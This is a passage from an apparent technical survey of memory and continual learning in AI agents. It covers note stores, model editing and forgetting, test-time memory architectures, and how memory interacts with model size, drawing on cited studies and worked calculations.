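The store had a limit of 8,192 tokens but levelled off at 3,858, so lack of room was not the cause. The researchers also pooled these runs with others that had a higher limit, which did not change how much was stored. The pooled figures were +3.2, −10.4 and −11.6, which leaves the early gain uncertain but not the later loss. Consolidating the store every 16 or 64 dialogues cut it to about 1,800 tokens, and the final differences were still negative.

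One possible cause is retrieval competition. An agent reads only a few notes at a time, so a new note can displace an old one. Suppose the coding agent retrieves three notes per task, and one in fifty new notes ranks above the one about the local database. After 150 more notes, we can expect three to rank above it, enough to push it out of the results and cause functional forgetting. Retrieval competition probably caused WorldMind's dip, since adding one retrieval slot fixed it.

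Competition is a less convincing explanation for IdeaBench, because the agent could read 1,024 tokens per question, more than half of the consolidated store. If competition were the main problem, shrinking the store should have helped much more. The notes themselves may have been misleading.

That would be negative transfer. WorldMind gives a clearer example. It tested a version that stored unedited records of successful tasks and retrieved them in the same way. On a measure that gives credit for partial success, the agent scored 36.0% with this version, 45.0% with no memory and 58.9% with the full system. A complete record includes many steps that worked for the old task but are wrong for the new one.

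Errors in the notes cause similar damage. In one of Auto-Dreamer's examples, the writer had wrongly noted that the agent should look at an adult and a baby elephant. The agent followed the note, received an error message and retried the impossible action 16 times. When Ren and colleagues replaced 20% of WorldMind's entries with false rules, its score on the basic tasks fell from 63.0% to 46.7%, below the 55.3% scored by a standard agent with no store of past tasks.

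### What a fair test has to compare

A reset comparison shows whether keeping experience helps, but not why. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists further comparisons, and *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark for reusable insights, adds the last one in this table:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same agent after a reset | The later tasks were easier, or the model could already do them |
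| The whole history in the context window | Any access to the past would have helped as much |
| Search in a fixed reference collection | Relevant text helps, whether or not it comes from experience |
| No memory but equal computation | The gain came from extra calls to the model |
| Irrelevant or shuffled notes of equal length | The agent benefited from a longer prompt, not from what the notes said |

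The measured benefit also depends on when the agent is tested. If a lesson adds 10 points immediately but only 4 after fifty unrelated tasks, the agent has retained 40% of the benefit. Researchers should also freeze the store during the test. On IdeaBench, Mem0 kept writing to its store while it answered the 50 questions, which produced small differences from the reset agent even before any training.

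It is also hard to reset only the memory. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares one agent that works through a series of research tasks with fresh copies that each do one task, using the same model and time limit. But the continuing agent keeps its code and results along with its session history, so a better score wouldn't show that it had learned a lesson. EdgeBench's comparison with restarted agents had the same weakness.

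Memory systems look less impressive in tests with stricter comparisons. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa et al., 2026) covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategy games. The tasks in each area share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent, which an agent can discover only by working through several of them. The agents often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had found. Plain in-context learning, which leaves earlier experience in the model's input, did better than the dedicated memory systems.

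This result weakens the case for external stores. The main comparisons for ReasoningBank, Auto-Dreamer and U-Mem did not include an agent with its whole history in context, so a simpler method might have matched some of their gains. Keeping the whole history won't work indefinitely, since a thousand long tasks won't fit in a context window. But for shorter sequences, researchers still need to show that selecting and rewriting experience is better than keeping all of it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built around office-style work with people, also concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for the software that connects models to their tools and memory.

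### More experience or more agents

A company could spend its budget on letting one agent build up experience or on putting several agents on each task. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied both options with LLMA-Mem, a memory system that stores past episodes, turns recurring successes into procedures, and tracks what each agent is good at.

They first compared teams with and without this memory on coding, research and database tasks, using four models. Memory raised the overall score in 11 of the 12 combinations, mostly by 0.3 to 3 points and once by 5.9. In the other combination, the score fell by 0.6.

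They then varied the team size on 16 research tasks. Averaging the scores they report for the quality of the work and for communication gives these results:

| Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-next-80B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 46.5 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 51.0 | 63.5 |
| 7 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 63.2 |

Larger teams usually did better, but a team of seven used five to seven times as many tokens per task as a single agent. Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller team can overtake a larger one when its memory lets it reuse experience better, but their data don't establish that explanation. All the teams in this experiment had memory, so the scores can't show how much experience contributed at each size, and with 16 tasks many of the differences may be noise.

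Their preferred measure of lifelong learning is also poorly suited to detecting it. It averages the running averages taken after each task, which gives early tasks far more weight. In a sequence of 16 tasks, the first counts 54 times as much as the last, although experience should help most at the end.

Another experiment is relevant to whether many copies of an agent can merge what they learn. On coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues compared private memories, one shared memory, and a mixture in which agents kept their own episodes but shared procedures. Private memories scored highest at 49.4, followed by the shared memory at 48.6 and the mixture at 46.9. The agents had different roles, such as writing code and checking it, and the researchers suspect that lessons from one role misled agents in another. The gaps are small and come from one model in one domain. But if shared lessons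 can mislead agents working on the same program, merging the experience of thousands of agents in different companies will require more than a shared database.

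## Writing experience into the model's weights

Notes change what an agent reads but not the model itself. Some researchers think an agent's gains in capability will last only if experience changes the model too. Their methods range from correcting single facts in the weights to adding small memory modules that continue to be trained while the agent works.

### Why change the weights

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context window, but nothing moves from the window into its weights. Behrouz and colleagues also doubt that making models larger solves this, because adding layers may not improve a model's ability to adapt quickly or keep learning. If they are right, scaling a model's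 size can't replace scaling its experience.

A lesson stored in the weights doesn't have to be searched for, takes up no room in the context window, and may generalise beyond the episode that produced it. Many experiences are stored in the same weights, so training tends to capture what they have in common. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* expresses this as a capacity requirement that grows as E^ν, where E is the amount of experience. For unrelated facts, ν is about 1, so ten times the experience needs about ten times the capacity. If the experiences share rules and ν is 0.6, it needs only about four times the capacity.

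Model editing, which corrects individual facts in a trained model, provides some evidence of this. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 corrections to a model with 7 billion parameters. With GRACE, a method that keeps corrections in a lookup table of internal states, the model answered 93% of the corrected questions in their original wording but only 8% of rephrased ones. After fine-tuning of its weights, the model answered 76% of the original questions and 69% of the rephrased ones, but it also changed its answers to 92% of unrelated questions. GRACE is also a poor proxy for written notes, because a language model that reads a correction as text can often apply it to a rephrased question.

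### Why new learning damages old learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability when a network trains on something new. It comes from the stability–plasticity trade-off, in which a network has to change enough to learn (plasticity) but not so much that it loses existing abilities (stability). Larger updates speed up learning but overwrite more of what the network learned before.

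The editing method ROME shows how the damage happens. It treats one layer of the model as a table W that turns a pattern of activity k, produced by a question, into a pattern v, which leads to the answer. To store a new answer, it changes the table by roughly

ΔW = (v − Wk) · kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the error in the old output, and the update removes it exactly. But a different question with pattern k′ now gets an output that has shifted by

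(v − Wk) · (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

The fraction measures how much the two patterns overlap. If it is 0, the other answer doesn't change. If it is 0.1, the other answer shifts by a tenth of the correction, which is probably harmless. But if 100 such edits push the answer in random directions, the typical total shift is 0.1 × √100 = 1 full correction. ROME's full formula reduces the overlap with common patterns but can't remove it.

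Researchers have three main remedies for catastrophic forgetting: mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to important weights, and confining new learning to a separate module. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, describe the first, called replay, as the dominant approach. Replay usually needs a store of old records, so an agent that learns in its weights may still have to keep them. Dorovatas and colleagues also warn that a separate module can itself suffer catastrophic forgetting if it keeps learning.

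### How full a memory can get

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* measures how full a parametric memory is with a load ratio:

ρ = I(E) / (κM)

where

- I(E) is the information the agent has to retain from its experience, in bits
- M is the number of memory parameters
- κ is how many bits each parameter can store, which the paper puts at about 2 on the basis of earlier studies

A billion memory parameters can therefore hold about 2 billion bits, or 10 million facts at 200 bits each. With 1 million such facts, ρ is 0.1, and with 10 million the memory is full and ρ is 1.

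The paper then adapts its proposed scaling law for external stores:

ε* − ε∞ ≈ max( a_E · E^(−α_E), a_M · M^(−α_M), a_U · U^(−α_U) ) + F(ρ)

As before, the largest term in the brackets represents the resource in shortest supply, with U now the computation spent on writing. The reading term has gone, because using the weights costs the same however much they store. F(ρ) is new and represents interference. It stays near zero until ρ approaches a critical value ρ*, then grows as new writes overwrite old content. One illustrative version is

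F(ρ) = 0.6 · (ρ/ρ*)² / (1 + (ρ/ρ*)²)

This adds 0.06 to the error at a third of the critical load, 0.30 at the critical load and 0.54 at three times that load. The researchers chose these constants to show the shape of the curve and did not measure them.

The critical load, ρ*, depends on where and how a system writes and may be far below 1. To stay under it, a memory needs at least I(E) / (κρ*) parameters. If ρ* were 0.01, the 10 million facts would need 100 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. A better way of writing could therefore save more space than a larger memory would add. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a small module added to an 8-billion-parameter model to memorise text. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 40% accuracy, while another training method reached 100% with a module of the same size.

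The formula is also testable. If interference depends only on ρ, a memory of 1 billion parameters with 1 million facts should have as much interference as one of 10 billion parameters with 10 million facts. Interference curves measured at different memory sizes should therefore coincide when plotted against ρ. Nobody has tested this, because existing studies vary either the size of the memory or the load, but not both.

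### How many edits a model survives

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, wrote false facts, such as a new twin city for Porto, into models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, one fact at a time. With the editing method ROME, almost every edit succeeded for the first 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, though the model gradually lost some earlier edits and unrelated facts. Then a single edit could make it forget nearly all the earlier edits and fail at basic language tasks.

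MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, lasted about 1,400 edits on the larger model and lost about a third as many earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way layers depend on each other. As edits accumulate, the edited layer drifts from its original state until the rest of the network can no longer use its output.

But ROME's sudden collapse was partly due to a software fault. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original code used two different versions of k in the same formula, which made some updates enormous. After they fixed this, the 6-billion-parameter model went through 5,000 sequential edits without collapsing. It preferred the new fact to the old one in 98% of cases, compared with 62% for the original code. The edits still did gradual damage. The score for leaving neighbouring facts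 unchanged fell from 81% when each edit started from a fresh model to 60% after 5,000 edits in a row.

Lack of space probably didn't stop the original ROME. At 200 bits each, 1,000 facts take up 200,000 bits. The table that ROME edits in the larger model has about 67 million parameters, which can hold about 134 million bits at the estimated 2 bits per parameter. Much of that space already holds knowledge from training, but the new facts would need only about 0.15% of the total.

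WISE copies the original table and writes edits only to the copy, called a side memory. For each question, a router measures how differently the copy and the original would respond, and uses the copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold. WISE also divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copy's weights, and merges the results.

Judging by the overall score, after 3,000 edits the better of two versions averaged about 60% on the corrected questions and their rephrasings, up from 36% for the unedited model. Its answers to unrelated questions were essentially unchanged. With a router that always picked the right side memory, it would have scored 75% on the corrected questions and 70% on the rephrasings, so much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong memory. Memory in the weights can therefore have a retrieval problem when designers divide it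 into modules.

| Method | Sequential edits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, original code | 100 to 1,000 | Collapse |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | About 1,400 | Collapse |
| WISE | 3,000 | Still works, with more errors |
| ROME, corrected code | 5,000 | No collapse, but gradual damage |

These counts are comparable only as rough orders of magnitude. Sequential MEMIT lasted for 1,400 edits in Gupta and colleagues' study, but when Wang and colleagues tested it on their 7-billion-parameter model, the model got only 2% of the corrected questions right after 100 edits. The two studies used different models and facts, and they defined success differently. Gupta and colleagues required only that the new fact be more probable than the old one, while Wang and colleagues required the right answer.

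The figures for other systems measure different things. MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in a single batch, which avoids disturbing the weights repeatedly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists 650,000 updates for MEMORYLLM, but that system keeps replacing old content and is tested only on what it has stored recently.

### Spending more computation on each write

A system can also write the same information more carefully. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, leave the model's weights fixed and store a text in eight trainable vectors. The model tries to reconstruct the text from these vectors, measures its errors, and adjusts the vectors to reduce them:

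m_new = m − α · ∇L(m)

Here m is the memory, L is the reconstruction error, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α sets the step size. The system can repeat this step several times. It then removes the text and answers questions from the memory alone.

In the main test, a small four-layer model had to store random pairs of two-character codes and supply the second code when given the first. Each code carries about 12 bits, and the eight vectors contain 1,024 numbers in total. If each number holds 2 bits, as the estimate for weights suggests, the results at different loads look like this:

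| Pairs stored | Approximate load ratio | Recall after one write step | Recall after five write steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 0.19 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.37 | 58.6% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 0.56 | 32.6% | 88.4% |

With 96 pairs, increasing the write steps from one to five raised recall from 32.6% to 88.4% without enlarging the memory. This fits the idea that the critical load depends on how a system writes to its memory. The load ratios are only a rough guide, since these vectors are not ordinary weights.

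The benefit was less consistent on natural language. More steps raised accuracy on questions about single sentences from 38.1% to 54.9% but made no difference on a set of short reasoning stories. GradMem starts each text with the same initial memory, so it tests storage rather than learning over time.

### Distilling past attempts into a prompt

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*, apply a similar idea to agents. Their system, EvoSC, also keeps the model's weights fixed. It stores experience in 20 learnable prompt tokens, which are trainable vectors that the model reads as if they were words. After a period of work, it consolidates its experience in four steps:

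1. **Collect successes.** The system keeps full records of tasks that the agent completed.
2. **Run a teacher.** The model reads many of these records, 20 in the largest setting, and chooses an action at each step of a task.
3. **Train a student.** The same model reads only 8 of the records, along with the 20 learnable tokens. Training adjusts the tokens until the student's actions match the teacher's.
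4. **Use the result.** The tokens now stand in for the 12 records the student didn't see. On later tasks, the agent uses them together with 20 records in ordinary text, so it benefits from 32 in all.

EvoSC also compares successful and failed attempts and writes short lessons in text, much as ReasoningBank does. Yu and colleagues tested the system with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. They also ran the database and operating-system tests without the learnable tokens, which isolates what consolidation adds. These are the success rates in percent:

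| Model and tasks | 16 records, text only | 16 records, with tokens | 32 records, text only | 32 records, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, database | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, operating system | 50.8 | 51.8 | 49.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, database | 74.2 | 75.2 | Out of memory | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, operating system | 58.8 | 59.4 | Out of memory | 56.4 |

Where both versions could run, consolidation added less than 2 points and sometimes nothing. On the database tasks with Llama, success averaged over all settings was 65.2% without the tokens and 65.1% with them. The clearer advantage is that EvoSC can use more experience than fits in the context window. On the knowledge-graph tasks, every rival system ran out of memory at 16 records, while EvoSC reached 42.7% with Llama and 45.2% with Qwen, its best results on those tasks. But more experience didn't always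 help. On the operating-system tasks, Qwen did worse with 32 records than with 16.

Much of EvoSC's improvement may also come from learning the test's requirements. On the database tasks, Llama's success rate rose from 24.8% with no past records to 71.2% with one, and the next 31 added only 6.6 points. These tasks require answers in an exact format, and an agent that departs from it fails immediately, so a single example could help a lot without teaching the agent much about databases.

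Yu and colleagues tested each domain separately and didn't check whether experience with databases helped with operating systems or with anything less closely related.

### Memories that train while the model runs

*Titans* (2025) describes a memory that updates as the model processes text, whereas EvoSC consolidates at intervals. Attention over a limited stretch of recent text serves as short-term memory, and a small neural network serves as long-term memory. A set of learned tokens, fixed while the model runs, contains general knowledge about the task.

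The long-term memory learns to associate each piece of input with related information. It changes most when its prediction is badly wrong, which the paper calls "surprise". In simplified form, the update after input x_t is

S_t = η · S_(t−1) − θ · ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α) · M_(t−1) + S_t

where M is the memory network's weights, ℓ is its prediction error, and S is accumulated surprise. The learned values η, θ and α set how long surprise lasts, how strongly new input counts and how fast old content fades. For the coding agent, a strange error message would cause a large update, and a routine line of output would cause almost none. Surprise carries over because, as *ATLAS* (2025) explains, an event can be worth remembering even after it has stopped being surprising.

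According to *Decision Titan* (2026), the forgetting and carry-over terms improved results over earlier test-time training, including on tests of finding a piece of information hidden in a long text. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the evidence for Titans comes from finite sequence tasks, not from an agent that keeps learning. *ATLAS*, from a team that overlaps with the Titans team, prefers the term "test time memorization" because learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. So Titans' memory may last no longer than a context window, even though Titans changes weights.

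Outside tests are limited too. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design details made the original results hard to reproduce. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a very small version of Titans stored up to 50 facts perfectly in training but recalled at most 40% of them when it had to complete a statement. Because the model was so small and the paper promotes a rival method, this result is weak evidence against the design at full size, but it does show that a network can store a fact without being able to produce it on demand.

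Behrouz and colleagues try to make such memories last longer with Hope, the model they introduce in *Nested Learning*. They describe an ordinary language model as working at two extreme speeds, with attention responding to every new token and the main knowledge layers never changing after training. Hope adds intermediate speeds by passing information through a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand. Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow ones keep knowledge longer, and the model may recover from a slow block some of what a fast one has lost.

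Hope also contains a modified version of Titans that generates some of its own training targets and adjusts its own learning rate. Developers can initialize the blocks with an existing model's weights, so they don't have to train everything from scratch.

Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on three text-sorting datasets, including one of banking enquiries, and introduced new categories in stages. Hope had the highest accuracy on all three, ahead of in-context learning and other continual-learning methods. This is better evidence of continual learning than a search for hidden facts, because the model has to remember old categories while learning new ones. But all the categories in a test belong to the same kind of task. The long-term benefit of slow memory is also less certain. *Memoir* (2026), a later study of test-time memory, acknowledges that its experiment didn't measure long-term forgetting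 and so can't validate slow consolidation.

None of these systems has shown that a skill gained during deployment helps on unrelated tasks. WISE comes closest to using what it stores more broadly. After 75 edits about recent people and events, a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary text about the same subjects rose from 21% to 37%. This shows generalisation only from one form of a fact to another. Evidence for the strong scaling claim would be something like a coding agent that got better at analysing laboratory data by working on payments software.

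### Combining context and weights

Dorovatas and colleagues propose that an agent learn in context while it works and through weight changes during occasional quiet periods. Their architecture has a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory that survives between tasks. While the agent works, it stores experiences and brings relevant ones back into its working memory, without changing the core model. During quiet periods, the system replays stored experiences and trains the core model on them. It can then compress or delete records that the model has absorbed. The design resembles the brain, which pairs a fast learning system with a slow one.

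Dorovatas and colleagues argue that an agent needs both a long-term store and weight updates. If it has only the store, its records either keep growing or lose important details when compressed, and the frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment. With only weight updates, every new experience risks damaging old knowledge. Rare updates reduce that risk but don't remove it, and Dorovatas and colleagues accept that methods for updating weights still need work.

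*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests a similar division, with experience that changes quickly kept in an external store and stable, frequently used lessons trained into the weights. The coding agent would keep its note about the nightly job in a file, where someone can correct it when the job changes. Its habit of checking which services the tests need would be a better candidate for training. Deciding when a lesson has proved reliable enough to train on is harder, since a mistake is much easier to remove from a file than from the weights.

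The best interval between writes isn't obvious. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites tests of TMEM, a system that writes to an add-on module after a set amount of text. TMEM did best when it wrote every 4,000 tokens on one conversation benchmark and every 12,000 on another. Writing more or less often lowered its scores, and the paper suggests this is because frequent writes fragment the memory, while infrequent ones compress too much at once.

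Dorovatas and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments. EvoSC combines written experience with a trained prompt, but does not train the core model. Its consolidation step added little when the text still fitted in the context window, which suggests that a fair test should give the agent more experience than the window can hold. To test for generality, researchers would also need a reset comparison, without the agent's notes, on tasks unlike those it had practised.

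## What model size contributes, with and without memory

Most experiments on notes and weight updates hold the model fixed and vary the memory. The joint scaling claim also depends on what a larger model can do without memory, and whether it gains more or less than a smaller one from the same experience. Researchers have measured the effect of size alone for years, but only a few studies compare the benefit of memory across models, and their results conflict.

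### Power laws for prediction

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula, which in slightly different notation is

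L(N, D) ≈ L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, L₀ is the loss that no amount of either removes, and researchers fit the other constants to data.

If a developer enlarges only the model, the loss levels off at L₀ + B / D^β, because neither of these terms depends on model size. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. If α and β are about equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of the budget. With a hundred times the computation, the best model is then ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should indeed grow in proportion.

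Pearce and colleagues found similar scaling laws for imitating an agent's behaviour and predicting its environment, but with coefficients that depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer (the component that divides the input into units). A developer therefore can't apply a language model's best balance of model size and data to a game-playing agent.

### Whether the strong claim can be tested

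Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that only the weak claim can be refuted. It would be false if loss stopped falling as models got more computation. But they consider it uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss mainly because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities. The strong claim doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a larger model fails to develop one, a defender can always reply that an even larger model will.

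Much of this dispute is about "emergent abilities", which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that by this definition almost everything a child learns is emergent. They prefer the criteria of Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who require an emergent ability to appear sharply and unpredictably.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argued in 2023 that such jumps may be a "mirage" produced by the method of scoring. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵:

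| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

As models get larger, they improve steadily at getting individual digits right, but their score on whole answers stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far off each answer was, instead of marking it right or wrong, the apparent jumps in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared. They could also create jumps in vision tasks by their choice of metric.

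The best reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A payments company can't use a bug fix that is 90% correct, so steady improvement in accuracy can still cause a sudden change in what a model is useful for. But if accuracy per digit rises smoothly, researchers can forecast when whole answers will become reliable, so anyone who makes this reply has to drop the claim that the change is unpredictable. Forecasting also makes the strong claim easier to test, because a forecast of a specific ability at a specific model size can turn out wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to register such forecasts in advance.

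Cai and colleagues come fairly close. They analysed 285 open models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, treating each score as the product of a few hidden skills. In their statistical model, each skill θ depends on size and data as follows:

θ = a + b · log N + c · log D + d · log N · log D

Here a stands for what a model's family contributes through its architecture and training methods, while b, c and d are the same for all families. An S-shaped curve then converts skills into a benchmark score, so a skill can grow steadily while the score seems to jump. Four skills were enough to describe the data, and they grew at different rates:

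| Skill | Effect of size (b) | Effect of data (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Making a model larger without training it on more text therefore helps its common sense about twice as much as its mathematics. These are associations across models that also differ in other ways, but they are evidence against the idea that size improves all abilities equally.

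Cai and colleagues also left out models such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, fitted the formula to smaller models in the same families and to models from other families, and predicted the missing scores. Nearly all the actual scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were wide for two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories), where scores did not rise consistently with size.

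This answers part of the objection, since it shows that researchers can predict how much better a larger model will be and state their margin of error. But the skills come from existing benchmarks, and the formula can't predict skills that those benchmarks don't measure. The objection still applies to the more ambitious part of the strong claim, which is about new abilities.

### How to tell whether memory replaces size

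A study needs at least four measurements to show how size and memory interact:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | P₁ | P₂ |
| **Large model** | P₃ | P₄ |

The interaction is the large model's gain from memory minus the small model's gain:

I = (P₄ − P₃) − (P₂ − P₁)

Size and memory reinforce each other if I is positive, and each partly replaces the other if it is negative. Suppose notes raise a small coding agent's success rate from 30% to 45% and a large agent's from 60% to 65%. The large agent gains 5 points and the small one 15, so I is −10 points, perhaps because the large agent could already guess much of what the notes contained. AdA's larger networks, by contrast, gained more from extra trials, so size and memory reinforced each other over a few minutes.

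The sign of I can depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose memory multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2.25 for every model. It lifts a weak model from 10% to 20%, a middling one from 50% to 69%, and a strong one from 90% to 95%. The gain in percentage points first grows and then shrinks, even though the odds multiplier is the same for all three. A larger gain in points is therefore weak evidence of reinforcement unless the gain is also larger on other scales.

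### A memory module that makes size matter less

The clearest case of replacement comes from Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*. They trained a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters to serve as a memory for specialised text: clinical notes, financial news and legal decisions on refugees. The training had two steps:

1. For each passage in the specialised text, a search found similar passages elsewhere in it and recorded which tokens came next.
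2. The module learned to produce the same predictions without searching, while also learning to predict the actual next token.

The module then works alongside a larger model whose weights stay fixed, and the system mixes their predictions:

p = λ · p_memory + (1 − λ) · p_model

where λ sets how much the memory counts. One module worked with every Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the averages over the three kinds of text:

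| | Without memory | With memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5B model** | 14.30 | 4.06 | 10.24 (72%) |
| **72B model** | 5.85 | 3.46 | 2.39 (41%) |

The smallest model with the memory module beat the largest one without it. Making the model 144 times larger divided perplexity by 2.4 without memory, but by only 1.2 with it. Memory therefore replaced part of the benefit of model size, whether that benefit is measured as a ratio or as an absolute difference.

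The module doubles the parameters of the smallest model and adds less than 1% to those of the largest, so the comparison is a little unfair. But extra parameters explain only a small part of the result, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the module had a perplexity of 9.98. Some of the convergence may also come from a floor on perplexity, since no model can predict specialised text perfectly.

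The more serious limitation is that the result covers only text prediction, not acting. The module learned from a fixed collection of documents rather than from its own attempts, and nobody tested whether it helped an agent finish a job. The result shows that a small memory can replace a great deal of model size when the model lacks knowledge of a field.

Even for knowledge, the pattern varies by task. *MeMo* (2026) puts knowledge in a separate memory model and compares versions of that model with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with two main models. The larger memory model always did better. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, its advantage grew from 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-32B to 6.1 with the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. On MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine several facts, the advantage shrank from 5.4 points to 0.5.

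### Agents of different sizes with the same memory system

The most direct test on agents is by Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*. Their system, ReMe, extracts lessons from successful and failed attempts, and deletes lessons that the agent often retrieves without success. They ran it on three Qwen3 models, each of which wrote its own lessons. One benchmark was AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The other was BFCL-V3, which tests whether agents call software tools correctly. These are the average success rates in percent:

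| Model | AppWorld, no memory | AppWorld, ReMe | BFCL-V3, no memory | BFCL-V3, ReMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 15.0 | 24.7 | 40.3 | 45.2 |
| 14B | 22.6 | 34.3 | 48.7 | 55.0 |
| 32B | 27.2 | 42.0 | 54.6 | 56.2 |

On AppWorld, the gain from memory grew with model size, from 9.7 points to 11.8 and then 14.8. But memory raised the odds of success by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 at every size, so it may have helped all three models about equally. On BFCL-V3, the gains from the smallest model to the largest were 4.8, 6.3 and 1.6 points, and the small gain at the largest size looks more like replacement. When the researchers stopped ReMe from updating its store during the test, the average gain across both benchmarks was about 3 points for every model.

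The 8-billion-parameter model with memory and the 14-billion-parameter model without it are roughly tied. The smaller model has a slightly higher chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (55.0% against 54.7%) but a slightly lower average success rate (34.9% against 35.6%). The paper's claim that memory lets the smaller model outperform the larger one is therefore true only on the first measure.

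The best evidence that model size and memory reinforce each other comes from agents that use a computer by looking at the screen. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compressed each recorded task into eight vectors, which keep visual details such as the position of a button. They gave models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters access to 10,000 of these records and retrieved ten for each task. The small models gained modestly, while the largest gained nearly 28 points on the recipe site Allrecipes and over 15 on Amazon.

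Wu and colleagues suggest that small models still make basic mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place, which ruin a good plan from memory. This is plausible and fits the idea in *MMLA* that stronger models benefit more from correct memories. But each model also encodes the records for its own use, so the larger models may have had better memories as well as been better at using them.

Other studies compare models of different strength, which is only loosely related to size. In Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Gemma-4-31B did far better on AppWorld than gpt-oss-120b, a model with about four times as many parameters. The researchers, at IBM, had each model turn its own past attempts into short guidelines, then put all of those guidelines in its instructions:

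| Model | No memory (%) | All guidelines (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 11.3 |

The gains do not consistently rise or fall with model strength, and the team treats differences below about 3 points as noise. The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or odds. The weakest model gained more points than DeepSeek, but its odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.1 for DeepSeek.

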